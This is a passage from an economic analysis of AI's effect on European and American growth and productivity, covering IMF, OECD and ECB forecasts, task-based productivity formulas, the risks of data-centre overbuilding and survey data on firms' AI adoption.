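The IMF underestimated 2025 growth in both economies, and by more in the euro area. In July 2025 it forecast euro area growth of 1%, and in October it raised the forecast to 1.2%, Reuters reported. The euro area actually grew by 1.5%. For the United States, the IMF's October forecast was 2.0%, compared with Tran's estimate of 2.2%.

A forecast made with less than three months of the year left was off by 0.3 points, as much as some estimates of what AI investment added to American growth. Euro area growth was helped by German public spending and perhaps by Irish output figures, which are distorted by the accounting of foreign multinationals, and neither of these has much to do with AI.

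In the last quarter of 2025, the euro area excluding Ireland grew faster than the United States, at an annualised 1.5% compared with 0.5%, according to the April 2026 edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. A long shutdown of the US federal government lowered American output that autumn. AI spending was already very high, but it was still too small a part of the economy to offset the loss.

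The IMF cut its forecast for euro area growth in 2026 from 1.1% in April to 0.9% in July, then raised it back to 1.1% in October. The Commission raised its 2026 forecast for the EU from 1.1% in spring to 1.4% in autumn, according to EconoTimes' *EU Growth Forecast Rises to 1.4% as Inflation Stays Above 3%* (2026).

Capital Economics' forecast for 2026 looks very accurate so far, since the OECD's current growth forecasts for both economies are almost identical to it. But Capital Economics published it before the energy shock, so it may have been right partly by luck. Oxford Economics' *Global Key themes 2026* (2025) was also right about the direction when it predicted that American growth would beat most forecasts despite fears of an AI bubble.

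### How the American boom reaches Europe

Europe gains from American data centres when it supplies something needed to build them. If a Taiwanese factory buys a Dutch machine to make more AI chips for a data centre in Texas, Dutch exports rise by the price of the machine, and Dutch GDP rises by that price minus the cost of any imported parts.

Worldwide demand for AI goods helped the EU in 2026, so it did better than its own AI spending would suggest. Xinhua's *EU economy shows resilience, but inflation, risks cloud outlook* (2026) reports that the European Commission attributes the sharp rebound in goods exports partly to worldwide demand for materials and components for AI and electricity networks.

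Asian suppliers have gained more than Europe has. The IMF raised its forecasts especially for countries that supply AI hardware, such as South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). The OECD expects South Korea to grow by 3.8% in 2026, helped by chip exports. Europe has only a few large suppliers, such as ASML, and they make up a small part of a much bigger economy.

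Europeans also gain when American technology shares rise. Euro area residents gained almost €200 billion on American shares in 2025. These gains are not part of GDP because they don't come from production. They can raise GDP if people spend more as a result, but the effect is small. If owners spent 3 cents of every extra euro, consumption would rise by €6 billion, or 0.04% of GDP. Pension funds and insurers hold many of the shares, so some of the people who benefit may not know they have gained.

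Higher interest rates have the opposite effect. The yield on ten-year US government bonds, the return from buying one and holding it until it matures, rose from 4.4% at the end of April 2026 to around 5.1% in the autumn. The Commission attributes the increase partly to inflation and partly to the large amount of long-term debt governments and companies are issuing. Investors can choose between American and European bonds, so European borrowers have to pay higher interest too.

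Lagarde named AI's "significant financing needs" as a key driver, apparently of rising long-term yields, and said the rise was not specific to the euro. A German manufacturer that borrows €10 million would pay €70,000 more a year if its interest rate rose by 0.7 percentage points, even if it had no plans to use AI. European savers who buy new bonds would earn more, but the Commission expects high interest rates to hold back housing construction and keep investment growth low.

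AI is probably not the largest cause of higher interest rates. The US federal government borrowed about $1.8 trillion to cover its deficit in the 2025 financial year, roughly six times what the hyperscalers are expected to raise from AI-related bonds in 2026. Energy prices have also pushed up inflation and led central banks to raise rates. The ECB raised its rates by a quarter of a percentage point in September.

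### What would happen if America is building too much

Companies are overbuilding if customers will not pay enough for computing to cover the cost of the data centres. Nobody can yet tell whether this is happening, because most of the revenue needed to cover that cost has yet to be earned. Oxford Economics ranks the AI boom among the largest technology booms of the past two centuries but considers the evidence for very large returns limited so far. According to Business Report's *Why the IMF is upgrading its global economic forecast for 2026* (2026), the IMF said in January 2026 that American technology investment was growing at its fastest pace since 2001, when the dot-com boom was collapsing.

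Official warnings became more specific during 2026. Prothom Alo's *IMF lifts 2026 global growth forecast but flags AI, trade risks* (2026) reported that in January the IMF was concerned that growth depended on a few sectors and that investors might lower their expectations of AI's effect on productivity. By the end of the year, the concern had shifted to debt. The Bank of England warned about the scale and breadth of AI financing. The OECD warned that disappointing profits could trigger a share sell-off, which debts between companies and lenders would amplify. Lagarde said the ECB was watching the bond market closely, especially long-term bonds. The Commission was concerned that a disorderly fall in share prices could cause financial stress.

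A fall in data-centre spending would directly reduce American GDP by less than the amount cut. If the four hyperscalers cut their 2026 budgets of roughly $730 billion by a third, they would spend $243 billion less. On the same assumptions as before, about $110 billion of the cut would affect AI projects in the United States. If imports made up 60% of that $110 billion, American GDP would fall by $44 billion, or about 0.14%, and foreign suppliers would lose the other $66 billion.

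A slowdown in AI spending could hurt companies that make machines for chip factories much more than it hurts chip makers. Suppose a chip maker has 100 machines and replaces ten each year. When demand for chips grows by 20%, it buys 30 machines: ten replacements and 20 additional ones. If demand then stays level, it needs only 12 replacements for its 120 machines. Its machine orders fall by 60%, although it sells as many chips as before. Orders at ASML, the Dutch machine maker, probably wouldn't follow this pattern so closely, because its customers order years ahead, but the Netherlands could lose exports even if AI spending merely stopped growing.

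The effect of a fall in share prices is easier to estimate for households than for banks and companies. Suppose euro area residents lost €1 trillion on their American shares in a crash, five times what they gained in 2025. If they spent 3 cents less for every euro lost, consumption would fall by €30 billion, or about 0.2% of GDP, which is no larger than the usual forecasting error.

A crash that also frightened lenders would do more economic damage. The OECD estimates that an AI share sell-off combined with high energy prices would lower world growth by 0.7 percentage points in 2027 and 0.6 in 2028, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OECD lifts 2026 global growth to 3.2%* (2026). The OECD's main forecast is growth of 3.3% in both years, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026), so the world economy would still grow by 2.6% in 2027 and 2.7% in 2028.

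If the euro area lost the same 0.7 points of growth that the OECD estimates for the world, it would grow by 0.5% in 2027 instead of the 1.2% the Commission forecasts. The loss could be larger, because high energy prices hurt Europe more than most regions. But energy prices also account for part of the 0.7 points, so a fall in technology shares alone would reduce growth by less.

Governments and households have less to fall back on than they did before the energy shock. The OECD warns that many households have been using up savings to keep spending. The Commission expects EU public debt to rise from 82.6% of GDP in 2025 to 85.6% in 2028, which leaves governments less room to support the economy.

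European AI companies would also lose funding, since much of it comes from American firms. But interest rates would probably fall for safe borrowers, which would help governments and home buyers.

### Whether spending less could help Europe

If the US has built too many data centres, Europe will have avoided that wasted spending, and European companies could rent the surplus computing capacity cheaply. Internet companies similarly bought fibre-optic capacity at low prices after the dot-com boom, because telephone companies had laid far more cable than they could use.

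But optical fibre lasts for decades, while Alphabet writes off its servers over six years. After a crash, a data centre's building and grid connection would stay useful longest. Most of these data centres would be in the United States, where companies could refit them with newer chips. Cheap American computing would help Europeans who rent it but make data centres in Europe even harder to finance.

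Waiting to buy can also pay off when equipment is getting cheaper. Suppose the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year. A European company that waits two years pays 49 for computing that would have cost 100, saving 51. If the equipment would have earned 40 a year, the company loses 80 in earnings and ends up 29 worse off. If a glut of computing would have cut those earnings to 20 a year, it loses only 40 and ends up 11 better off. The later buyer also has newer equipment that will last longer, which makes waiting somewhat more attractive than these figures suggest.

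Companies save by waiting only if they have the money, permits and customers to build later. Much of Europe's low spending did not come from a decision to wait. Companies that could not get a grid connection in 2026 may not get one in 2028 either, and a start-up that failed for lack of funding cannot benefit when chips become cheaper.

European pension funds and households are also exposed to the American AI boom through the US shares they own, and they will bear part of the loss if the data centres turn out to be worth less than they cost.

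## What forecasters expect for European productivity

Most economists who have estimated the effect for the euro area expect AI to add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (TFP) growth over the next decade. Estimates for the United States vary more, from less than 0.1 points to about 0.7. These figures depend on how much businesses use AI, regardless of who built it, so Europe's low spending on data centres and start-ups barely affects them. That spending matters far more in a smaller group of models in which AI speeds up research.

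### The task-based formula

Most of the estimates use a method that the economist Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set out in 2024. Acemoglu divides the economy's work into tasks, such as drafting a contract or laying bricks, and multiplies four numbers:

TFP gain = exposure × adoption × labour saving × labour's share of costs

Exposure is the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI could help with or perform. Adoption is the share of those tasks for which firms use AI, usually because it saves more than it costs. The labour saving is the proportion by which AI reduces the labour each task needs. The last number accounts for the offices and machines a firm still has to pay for when it needs fewer hours of work.

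Suppose an economy produces €1,000 of output, of which €400 comes from tasks exposed to AI, and firms use AI for half of those tasks, worth €200. If AI cuts the labour needed for these tasks by 30%, and labour is half their cost, firms save 15% of €200, or €30. The economy can then produce the same output with 3% fewer resources, so TFP rises by about 3%.

This multiplication relies on a result called Hulten's theorem, which holds only for small changes. Misch, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe*, a working paper from the IMF, warn that the method cannot capture new industries or faster scientific discovery. They also list the numbers Acemoglu used for the United States:

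19.9% × 23% × 27% × 53% ≈ 0.66%

That is the total gain over ten years, or about 0.07 points a year. The 23% adoption figure comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images. It may be too low for language models, because firms often have to build computer vision systems for one purpose, whereas an office worker can start using a chatbot in minutes.

### How the ECB arrives at about 0.2 points a year

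In the slowest scenario that Lane presented for the ECB in March 2026, AI could affect tasks worth 40% of GDP, 40% of employees use it after ten years, and it raises productivity in the affected tasks by 40%. Multiplying these figures gives a productivity gain of 6.4% over ten years, or about 0.6 percentage points a year, but the ECB reports a gain of only about 0.2 points a year.

The notes to Lane's chart list no further inputs, but Lane cites Acemoglu for the approach, and two steps from that approach would account for the difference. The first step converts the productivity gain into a cost saving. An insurance clerk who goes from handling ten claims a day to 14 is 40% more productive, but each claim takes 1/1.4, or 71%, of the time it did, so the saving is 29%. The second step multiplies that saving by labour's share. *The Past, Present and Future of European Productivity* (Bergeaud,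 2024) used a share of 48% for the euro area.

| Step | Total over ten years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40% exposure × 40% adoption × 40% productivity gain | 6.4% | 0.62 |
| Use the 29% cost saving instead of the 40% gain | 4.6% | 0.45 |
| Multiply by labour's 48% share | 2.2% | 0.22 |

The same calculation fits the bank's faster scenarios, in which adoption reaches 40% after three years and then rises more slowly. If adoption reached 60% after ten years, the gain would be 3.3% with 40% of GDP exposed and 4.1% with 50% exposed. This is about 0.3 to 0.4 points a year, the range Lane reports.

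The bank's staff may still have used a different method. Canepa reported for Reuters that Lane expected at least 1.5 points over ten years with slow adoption, below the 2.2 in the table. Bergeaud also keeps only 40% of exposed tasks, leaving out those in which AI would cost too much. Applying that reduction instead of the conversion to cost savings would give 1.2%.

The slow scenario already looks out of date because adoption has passed the level it reaches only after ten years. In an ECB survey, 52% of euro area workers used AI in 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026). However, the survey includes workers who only occasionally draft an email with AI, while the formula assumes that adopters use it for all their exposed tasks. The fast scenario, which is closer to the survey data, may therefore overstate the gain.

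### Why the estimates differ

Small changes to each number produce very different results, because the changes multiply. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used Acemoglu's formula and arrived at a gain ten times as large:

60% × 50% × 40% × 57% ≈ 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 points a year

Their estimate of exposure to AI is three times Acemoglu's, because they took it from a study that compares AI with human abilities instead of rating individual tasks. Their estimate of adoption is 2.2 times as high, because they assume that computing costs fall by 22% a year, which makes AI worthwhile for more tasks. Their estimate of the labour saving is 1.5 times as high, mainly because they include an experiment with programmers that Acemoglu considered too narrow. With the lowest and highest inputs they found in the literature, their estimate of the productivity gain ranges from 0.07 to 1.24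 percentage points a year.

Bergeaud's estimate for the euro area is between the two:

43% × 40% × 35% × 48% ≈ 2.9% over ten years, or 0.29 points a year

Bergeaud counts an occupation as exposed if its score is above the average, which is a fairly arbitrary threshold. A second method, in which GPT-4 rated almost 17,000 task descriptions, gave an exposure of 52% instead of 43%. With other plausible inputs, the estimated ten-year productivity gain ranges from 1.3% to 4.5%.

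The studies also treat the experiments inconsistently. Lane describes one in which ChatGPT cut the time for professional writing tasks by 40%. Someone who needs 40% less time can produce 67% more per hour, yet Aghion and Bunel list the same result as a productivity gain of 40%. They then use productivity gains directly as cost savings. This happens to give the right saving for the writing experiment but overstates it for a customer service study that measured how many more problems each agent solved per hour.

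In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and colleagues make two choices that raise their estimates: they assume that AI saves 30% on affected tasks, and they apply the saving to capital as well as labour, since a clerk who finishes sooner also frees a desk and a computer. They therefore don't multiply by labour's share, which roughly doubles the result compared with Bergeaud's method.

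Their headline figures also measure labour productivity. If AI raises TFP, investment becomes more profitable and firms buy more equipment, which raises output per hour further. If capital earns a third of income and grows as fast as output, labour productivity grows 1.5 times as fast as TFP. The OECD's earlier *Miracle or Myth?* gives figures close to that ratio, with the same scenarios adding 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 to labour productivity growth.

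*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025), which covers only the United States, assumes that AI could substantially affect 40% of GDP, the same share as in the ECB's lowest case. It estimates a productivity gain of only 1.5% by 2035. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) gives a US range of 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points of TFP growth a year.

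The table converts the yearly and total figures where the source gives only one of them.

| Estimate | Economy | Measure | Points a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | United States | TFP | 0.07 | 0.66% over ten years |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | United States | TFP | about 0.15 | 1.5% by 2035 |
| Filippucci and colleagues | United States | TFP | 0.3–0.7 | 3–7% over ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | Advanced economies | TFP | 0.68 | 6.8% over ten years |
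| Misch and colleagues | 31 European countries | TFP | about 0.2 | 1.1% over five years |
| Lane, slow adoption | Euro area | TFP | about 0.2 | about 2% over ten years |
| Bergeaud | Euro area | TFP | 0.29 | 2.9% over ten years |
| Lane, fast adoption | Euro area | TFP | 0.3–0.4 | 3–4% over ten years |
| Filippucci and colleagues | United States, UK | Labour productivity | 0.4–1.3 | 4–14% over ten years |
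| Filippucci and colleagues | Italy, Japan | Labour productivity | 0.2–0.8 | 2–8% over ten years |

Dividing the OECD's labour productivity figures for Italy by 1.5 gives 0.13 to 0.53 percentage points of total factor productivity growth a year, which covers all the estimates for the euro area. The European estimates therefore differ less than their headline figures suggest, while the American ones differ by a factor of ten even when they measure the same thing.

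Aghion and Bunel also made an estimate without the formula. Labour productivity growth in Europe rose by 1.3 points a year during the spread of electricity in the 1920s, and American growth rose by 0.8 points during the computer boom after 1995. If AI has a similar effect, it will add between 0.8 and 1.3 points a year to productivity growth. This approach allows for new industries and reorganised factories, but it assumes that AI is among the most important technologies of the past century. Europe also gained much less than the United States from the computer boom, so the American figure may be a poor guide for Europe.

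### The IMF economists' estimate and the cost of regulation

Misch and colleagues applied the formula to 31 European countries, combining different assumptions about AI's abilities and adoption into 44 scenarios. In their preferred scenario, AI raises European TFP by about 1.1% over five years. They assume five years rather than Acemoglu's ten because they expect AI's abilities and costs to change too much over a longer period. The shorter period doubles the yearly gain from 0.11 to 0.22 percentage points without changing the total.

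High-wage countries gain most because replacing an hour of work there saves more money, and because they have more banks and other office-based industries. In the preferred scenario, the gain is about 2% in Luxembourg and less than 0.5% in Romania. If that is right, AI will make poorer European countries catch up with richer ones more slowly. The estimates for rich countries are also the least certain. Norway's gain is 5.1% in one scenario and near zero in others.

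The study includes one of the few estimates of how much regulation could reduce the gains from AI:

| Rules | Reduction in the productivity gain |
|---|---|
| Data privacy laws | 10% |
| EU AI Act | about 15% |
| National licensing and training rules for occupations | about 15% |
| All three together | over 30% |

A 30% reduction would lower the European gain from 1.1% to about 0.8%. In an economy the size of the EU's, the difference would be worth about $70 billion a year by the end of the five years.

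Misch and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that rules halve AI's usefulness wherever they apply, and the percentages depend on this assumption. They chose a half as a compromise between no effect and a complete block. The results therefore show how much of the economy the rules cover, but not how strongly they deter firms. If the rules reduced AI's usefulness by a tenth instead, the combined loss would be roughly 6%. The calculation also leaves out any benefits of the rules, such as fewer harmful errors.

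National licensing rules reduce the expected productivity gains in this calculation as much as the AI Act does, though they get far less attention. Many of them predate generative AI and require a qualified person to do certain work, so a firm may gain little from a system that could do part of it. Changing the AI Act would leave these rules in place.

### How much wider the gap with the United States could become

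Only estimates that treat both regions in the same way can show whether AI will widen the gap. Bergeaud's estimate of 0.29 points for the euro area is four times Acemoglu's figure for the United States. The difference arises because Bergeaud assumes that AI can do more, so it is not evidence that Europe will gain four times as much.

In the OECD's study of the G7, AI adds more to annual productivity growth in the United States than in Italy in every scenario. The difference is 0.2 percentage points if firms adopt AI slowly and 0.5 if they adopt it fast. Over ten years, this would raise American output per hour by 2% to 5% relative to Italy's.

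Filippucci and colleagues attribute the difference to industry mix and adoption. The five industries most exposed to AI, which include finance and professional services, make up about a quarter of the American economy but only around 15% of the Italian and German economies. They also expect between 30% and about 60% of firms in the United States and Germany to use AI in their core business by 2034, compared with 15% to 50% in France and Italy. Germany is therefore at a disadvantage only in its industry mix, while Italy is at a disadvantage in both.

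If the whole euro area gained only as much from AI as Italy, and nothing else changed, its 13% gap with the United States in output per hour would grow to about 15% with slow adoption and 17% with fast adoption. The actual increase would probably be smaller, since Germany and some smaller countries are likely to gain more than Italy. Fast adoption would make Europeans richer but still widen the gap, because Americans would gain more.

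The IMF working paper suggests a much smaller effect. With Acemoglu's assumptions for both regions, Europe would gain slightly more than the United States (about 0.8% compared with 0.7%) because of its mix of industries. This conflicts with the OECD's finding, but the IMF paper's European figure is an average of 31 countries, including financial centres such as Luxembourg and Switzerland, while the OECD's G7 comparison covers only the largest economies.

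Misch and colleagues then use a European adoption rate of 18% instead of 23%, because European wages are lower. Reducing the 0.8% estimate in proportion gives about 0.6%, so the United States would move ahead by only 0.1% over the whole period. Their preferred European estimate of 1.1% is higher than the American 0.7% almost entirely because they assume more capable AI, and the American figure would presumably rise too under the same assumption.

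For Europeans' own incomes, the speed of adoption matters more than the gap. GDP per head in the euro area has grown by 0.7% a year since 2004, according to Bergeaud. Suppose it starts at €40,000 and continues at that rate, and each point of TFP growth adds one point to income growth:

- Without AI: 40,000 × 1.007¹⁰ ≈ €42,900
- With 0.2 points a year from AI: 40,000 × 1.009¹⁰ ≈ €43,700
- With 0.4 points a year from AI: 40,000 × 1.011¹⁰ ≈ €44,600

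By the tenth year, fast adoption would be worth about €900 more per person a year than slow adoption. Even with fast adoption, euro area incomes would grow by only 1.1% a year, about half the long-run American rate of 2%.

### Where investment enters the calculation

The task-based formula has no term for AI investment, so it gives the same productivity gain for two countries with the same industries and equal use of AI by firms, even if only one of them has data centres. The gap in venture capital and data-centre spending therefore does not directly explain any of the difference between the OECD's estimates for the United States and Italy.

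Investment does affect the inputs to these forecasts. When American cloud companies build more data centres and computing becomes cheaper, AI is worth using for more tasks in both Europe and the United States. Aghion and Bunel's 50% adoption figure is based on this effect. Local investment can matter too. Filippucci and colleagues count digital infrastructure, including data centres, among the things that help firms adopt AI. But Misch and colleagues found that wages predicted past adoption in Europe better than the cost of capital did.

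Firms also have to invest to use AI. A BNP Paribas literature review describes a study in which a TFP gain of 2.4% over ten years raises world GDP by 4%. The bank stresses that such benefits require a lot of extra spending on equipment and skills. If European firms struggle to finance that spending, Europe could achieve the forecast TFP gain and still miss part of the rise in output.

This spending can temporarily make productivity look worse, an effect economists call the productivity J-curve. If five of a firm's 100 employees spend a year reorganising its work around AI, its measured output falls by roughly 5% that year, and the benefits come later. The Penn Wharton Budget Model projects that AI's yearly contribution to American growth will not peak until 2032, at 0.2 percentage points. Weak European productivity figures in 2026 or 2027 would therefore not show that the forecasts were wrong.

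### If AI speeds up research

In the task-based formula, AI stops adding to productivity growth once every firm that can profit from it uses it. Productivity is then higher but grows no faster than before. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only while it was spreading. A microscope, by contrast, can keep raising growth because it helps scientists make further discoveries.

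If AI works as a tool for discovery, like the microscope, it could permanently raise the growth rate. Pinelli (2026) describes this possibility in *Productivity, Innovation and the Use of AI*, a summary of a European Commission research conference. A permanent increase of 0.3 percentage points a year adds 3% to output after ten years, the same as a one-off 3% gain spread over that decade. After 30 years, the permanent increase adds over 9%, while the one-off gain is still 3%.

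Bergeaud explains one way this could happen. New ideas often combine old ones, and there are far more possible combinations than researchers can examine. AI could discard the useless ones and suggest promising ones that nobody had considered. Neither Bergeaud nor Aghion and Bunel include this effect in their estimates, because they have no good way to measure it.

Some models go further and include AI systems that do research. The number of human researchers grows slowly, but a company can use the income from one discovery to buy more chips and run more AI researchers. These may then find ways to make AI more efficient, which has the same effect as adding more of them. If doubling the research effort more than doubles their efficiency, each round of progress comes faster than the last. If efficiency less than doubles, progress slows down again because good ideas become harder to find.

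Computing power then becomes a major input into research, as Lane notes, and the investment gap matters much more. Suppose two regions have the same number of good researchers, but one has 17 times as much computing power, which is roughly the American lead over Europe in high-end AI computing. If computing has a weight of one-tenth in producing ideas and researchers have the rest, the region with more computing produces about 1.3 times as many ideas (17^0.1). If computing's weight rises to one-half, that region produces about four times as many (17^0.5).

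Europe would still benefit from discoveries made elsewhere, because ideas spread and companies sell products based on them abroad. Bergeaud found that European institutions produced between 23% and 29% of the scientific articles cited in patents for six new technologies, including gene editing and self-driving vehicles, but firms elsewhere often turned the findings into products. European firms could likewise develop products from research done elsewhere. European laboratories could also rent American computing power, but they would depend on owners who might keep their best systems for their own research.

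Lane describes the effects on trade as similarly mixed. If American companies become more productive and lower their prices, European wages will buy more. But if those companies also drive European competitors out of advanced industries, Europe may lose more than it gains from cheaper imports.

### How hard-to-automate tasks limit growth

The main objection to forecasts of very fast growth is that the slowest tasks hold back the rest. Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight years to test on patients. If AI reduced the design time to nothing but did not shorten the trials, the drug would still take eight years, and a company could complete at most 25% more projects in the same time.

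The same limit applies to the whole economy. If machines take over tasks that account for half of all costs and do them for free, while the other half costs as much as before, total costs fall by half and output can at most double. Further growth would depend on automating the remaining tasks or finding ways to do without them.

Jones and Tonetti, economists at Stanford University, have studied how past automation raised productivity. They argue that a firm replaces workers with a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch brings no gain at first. Gains come later because machines have improved at least five percentage points a year faster than people. If a translation costs €100 either way today, and the human's price stays the same while the machine's falls by 5% a year, the machine will do it for about €60 in ten years.

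This finding supports both sides. Estimates based on today's savings may miss much of the eventual benefit. But as machine work becomes cheap, people spend a smaller share of their money on it, so further improvements matter less. Most of the remaining spending goes to work in which productivity rises slowly, such as nursing or repairing old buildings.

*Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2025) allows for this effect, which economists associate with William Baumol. If AI halves the price of legal advice but people buy only slightly more of it, the legal industry shrinks as a share of the economy. The Penn Wharton Budget Model instead projects that shifts between industries will add a lasting 0.04 percentage points a year to American growth, because the industries most exposed to AI already have faster productivity growth.

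### Estimates from before the AI systems of 2026

Nearly all these estimates rely on evidence about much older AI. Filippucci and colleagues judge exposure by what language models could do in 2023, either alone or with additional software. Many of the experiments behind the cost savings tested early versions of ChatGPT or coding assistants. According to Lane, AI agents, which can plan and carry out long series of steps with little supervision, became widely known only in January 2026.

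The ECB's scenarios are from March 2026, but they take the gain per task from an average of earlier studies. They allow for better AI mainly by raising the share of GDP exposed to AI to 50% or 60%.

Some researchers have raised their estimates. In *AI can boost productivity*, Bergeaud, González-Torres Fernández and colleagues (2025) put the euro area gain at 0.35 points a year, up from Bergeaud's 0.29, but their estimate falls to 0.29 when they account for how well prepared each country is. A later version of the OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* raised its estimate of the TFP gain from 0.25–0.6 points a year to 0.3–0.9, according to the abstract quoted on a Japanese economics blog (himaginary, 2025, *奇跡か伝説か?*).

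Other forecasters have kept their numbers. Aghion and Bunel repeated their 2024 estimates in a later newspaper article, *Ignore the doomsayers*. The IMF economists repeated the 1.1% figure in *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend* in November 2025, and argued that larger gains would depend on a deeper single market and well-adjusted regulation. Misch and colleagues reissued their working paper in 2026 with the same method.

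More capable AI could change the results a great deal. Suppose it can help with tasks worth 60% of euro area GDP, firms use it for 60% of them, and it halves the labour they need. The formula then gives:

60% × 60% × 50% × 48% ≈ 8.6% over ten years, or about 0.8 points a year

That is four times the ECB's slow scenario, and it excludes any contribution from faster research. None of these inputs is a forecast, and firms may take much longer to reorganise their work than AI takes to improve. But a low estimate based on what AI could do in 2023 is weak evidence that AI's effect on European productivity will be small.

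## Whether Europe can gain from AI that others build and own

An AI model saves a German engineer the same amount of time whether it comes from America or Berlin. Forecasts of European productivity therefore depend mainly on how fast firms adopt AI, and hardly at all on who owns it. This supports an argument that the investment gap overstates Europe's loss because most of the gain comes from using AI, which anyone can rent, and using it takes much less capital than building it.

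### Renting AI instead of building it

Suppose a German machine maker pays €100,000 a year for an American model, and its engineers save time worth €400,000. The firm is €300,000 better off without building a model itself. If a German company had supplied the model at the same price and made a profit of €30,000, Germany would have gained €330,000, only a tenth more.

Renting AI works well for Europe as long as it costs much less than it is worth to the firms that use it. If the American supplier charged €350,000, it would take most of the benefit and the machine maker would gain only €50,000.

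Lane similarly argues that firms in a region that mainly uses AI need less investment of their own if they can benefit from models and data centres elsewhere. In one of Lane's scenarios, investors move money from Europe to the United States and China, but Europeans still earn high incomes because they license foreign AI. Lane does not present this as a forecast, and warns in the same speech that dependence on foreign technology could limit Europe's gains.

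Staff at the ECB, where Lane works, regularly interview large companies and used to spend about an hour writing up each conversation. They now use an AI tool that drafts the summary from a transcript, and the work takes 20 to 30 minutes. The time saved doesn't depend on where the tool's developer is based.

### What Europeans pay for American technology

Lane's main evidence is that payments by euro area residents to owners of intellectual property in the United States grew fivefold in a decade, or about 17% a year. Lane considers this consistent with the idea that investment in leading countries also raises productivity abroad.

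The same payments are also income that leaves the euro area. If they grew fivefold again over the next ten years, Europeans would be paying 25 times as much as at the start. The increase can support either side of the argument because it measures only what Europeans pay, not what they gain. A firm whose fees rose from €1 million to €5 million may be using five times as much technology or paying five times the price for the same technology.

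The payments are also a poor measure of spending on AI. Lane notes that many of them are fees that European subsidiaries pay to their American parent companies, which include drug and medical device makers as well as technology firms. If an American company moved its patents from Bermuda to California, its Irish subsidiary's fees would start to count as payments to the United States, even though nobody in Ireland would be using more technology.

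Some of the money Europeans spend on American AI comes back through the American shares they own, but the people who gain are often not those who pay. For example, a household in Munich may own shares in the company that sells an AI subscription to a small firm in Porto.

### How many firms use AI

If most of the gain from AI comes from using it, how much Europe benefits depends on how much its firms use it. Survey estimates of that use vary widely because the survey questions differ.

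Two-thirds of the 5,000 firms in an ECB survey at the end of 2025 said their employees used AI. The share was 60% among firms with fewer than ten employees and almost 90% among those with at least 250. But only 7% of firms used AI significantly. An ECB survey of individuals found that 40% of employees used AI at work in 2025, up from 26% in 2024. Personal computers and the internet took about a decade to reach 40%.

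Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, reports much lower use. The share of EU firms using at least one AI technology rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to the European Data Portal. Most of the increase came after 2023, with the share rising from 8.1% that year to 13.5% in 2024, as The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025) reported. Eurostat covers only firms with ten or more employees, which should raise its figure, so the lower result must come mainly from the question it asks. The ECB survey counts a firm as using AI even if an accountant only occasionally tidies up an email with ChatGPT, but the same firm might well tell Eurostat that it does not use AI in its business.

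US figures for business use of AI changed when the Census Bureau reworded its survey question. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), the bureau asked until November 2025 whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", and has since asked whether it uses AI in "any of its business functions". A bakery that uses AI only to write advertisements could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Under the new wording, between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026, according to a government working paper described by TechInformed.

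The results also depend on whether each firm or each job counts equally. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18% of American firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Suppose nine firms have ten workers each and a tenth firm has 110. If only the large firm and one small firm use AI, 20% of the firms use it, but those firms employ 60% of the workers.

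The American and Eurostat figures look almost equal, but the comparison probably overstates AI use in the EU relative to the US. The Census Bureau includes very small firms, which use AI less than large ones, and Eurostat leaves them out. On the other hand, the American data are more recent, and AI use in the EU was growing quickly.

The European Investment Bank (EIB) provides a fairer comparison because it asks EU and American firms the same questions. In 2025, 37% of EU firms and 36% of American ones used generative AI (EIB, 2025). Ipsos' *EIB Investment Survey 2025* gives the sample as 11,990 firms in the EU and 801 in the United States, all outside finance and with at least five employees. With so few American firms, their share has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so the two results are effectively equal. On a broader question about big data analytics and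 AI, Revoltella and colleagues report 46% for the EU and 40% for the United States.

American firms use AI for more purposes, however. In the EIB survey, 81% of the American firms that used AI applied it in more than two activities, compared with 55% of the EU firms that used it. That works out to about 29% of all American firms and 20% of all EU firms.

| Survey and period | Who answered | What counts as use | Share |
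|---|---|---|---|
| Eurostat, 2025 | EU firms with at least ten employees | At least one AI technology | 20% |
| US Census Bureau, December 2025 to May 2026 | American firms, including very small ones | AI in any business function | 17–20% |
| EIB, 2025 | Non-financial firms with at least five employees | Generative AI | EU 37%, US 36% |
| EIB, 2025 | The same firms | Big data analytics and AI | EU 46%, US 40% |
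| ECB, late 2025 | Euro area firms of all sizes | Any use by employees | about 67% |
| ECB, late 2025 | The same firms | Significant use | 7% |
| ECB, 2025 | Euro area employees | Personal use at work | 40% |

This helps explain why ECB researchers disagree. Lane said in March 2026 that firms used AI significantly less in Europe than in the United States. In *Innovation without borders*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues describe use in twelve EU countries as broadly comparable with American use. They are right about how many firms use AI at all, but the EIB figures support Lane on how widely each firm applies it.

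More recent European figures also show a lot of shallow use. In a survey published in October 2026, 42% of small and medium-sized EU companies said they used AI or "algorithmic management", meaning software that helps managers with tasks such as scheduling. Most of those companies called their use limited and experimental, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). The 42% overstates AI use because some algorithmic management involves no AI.

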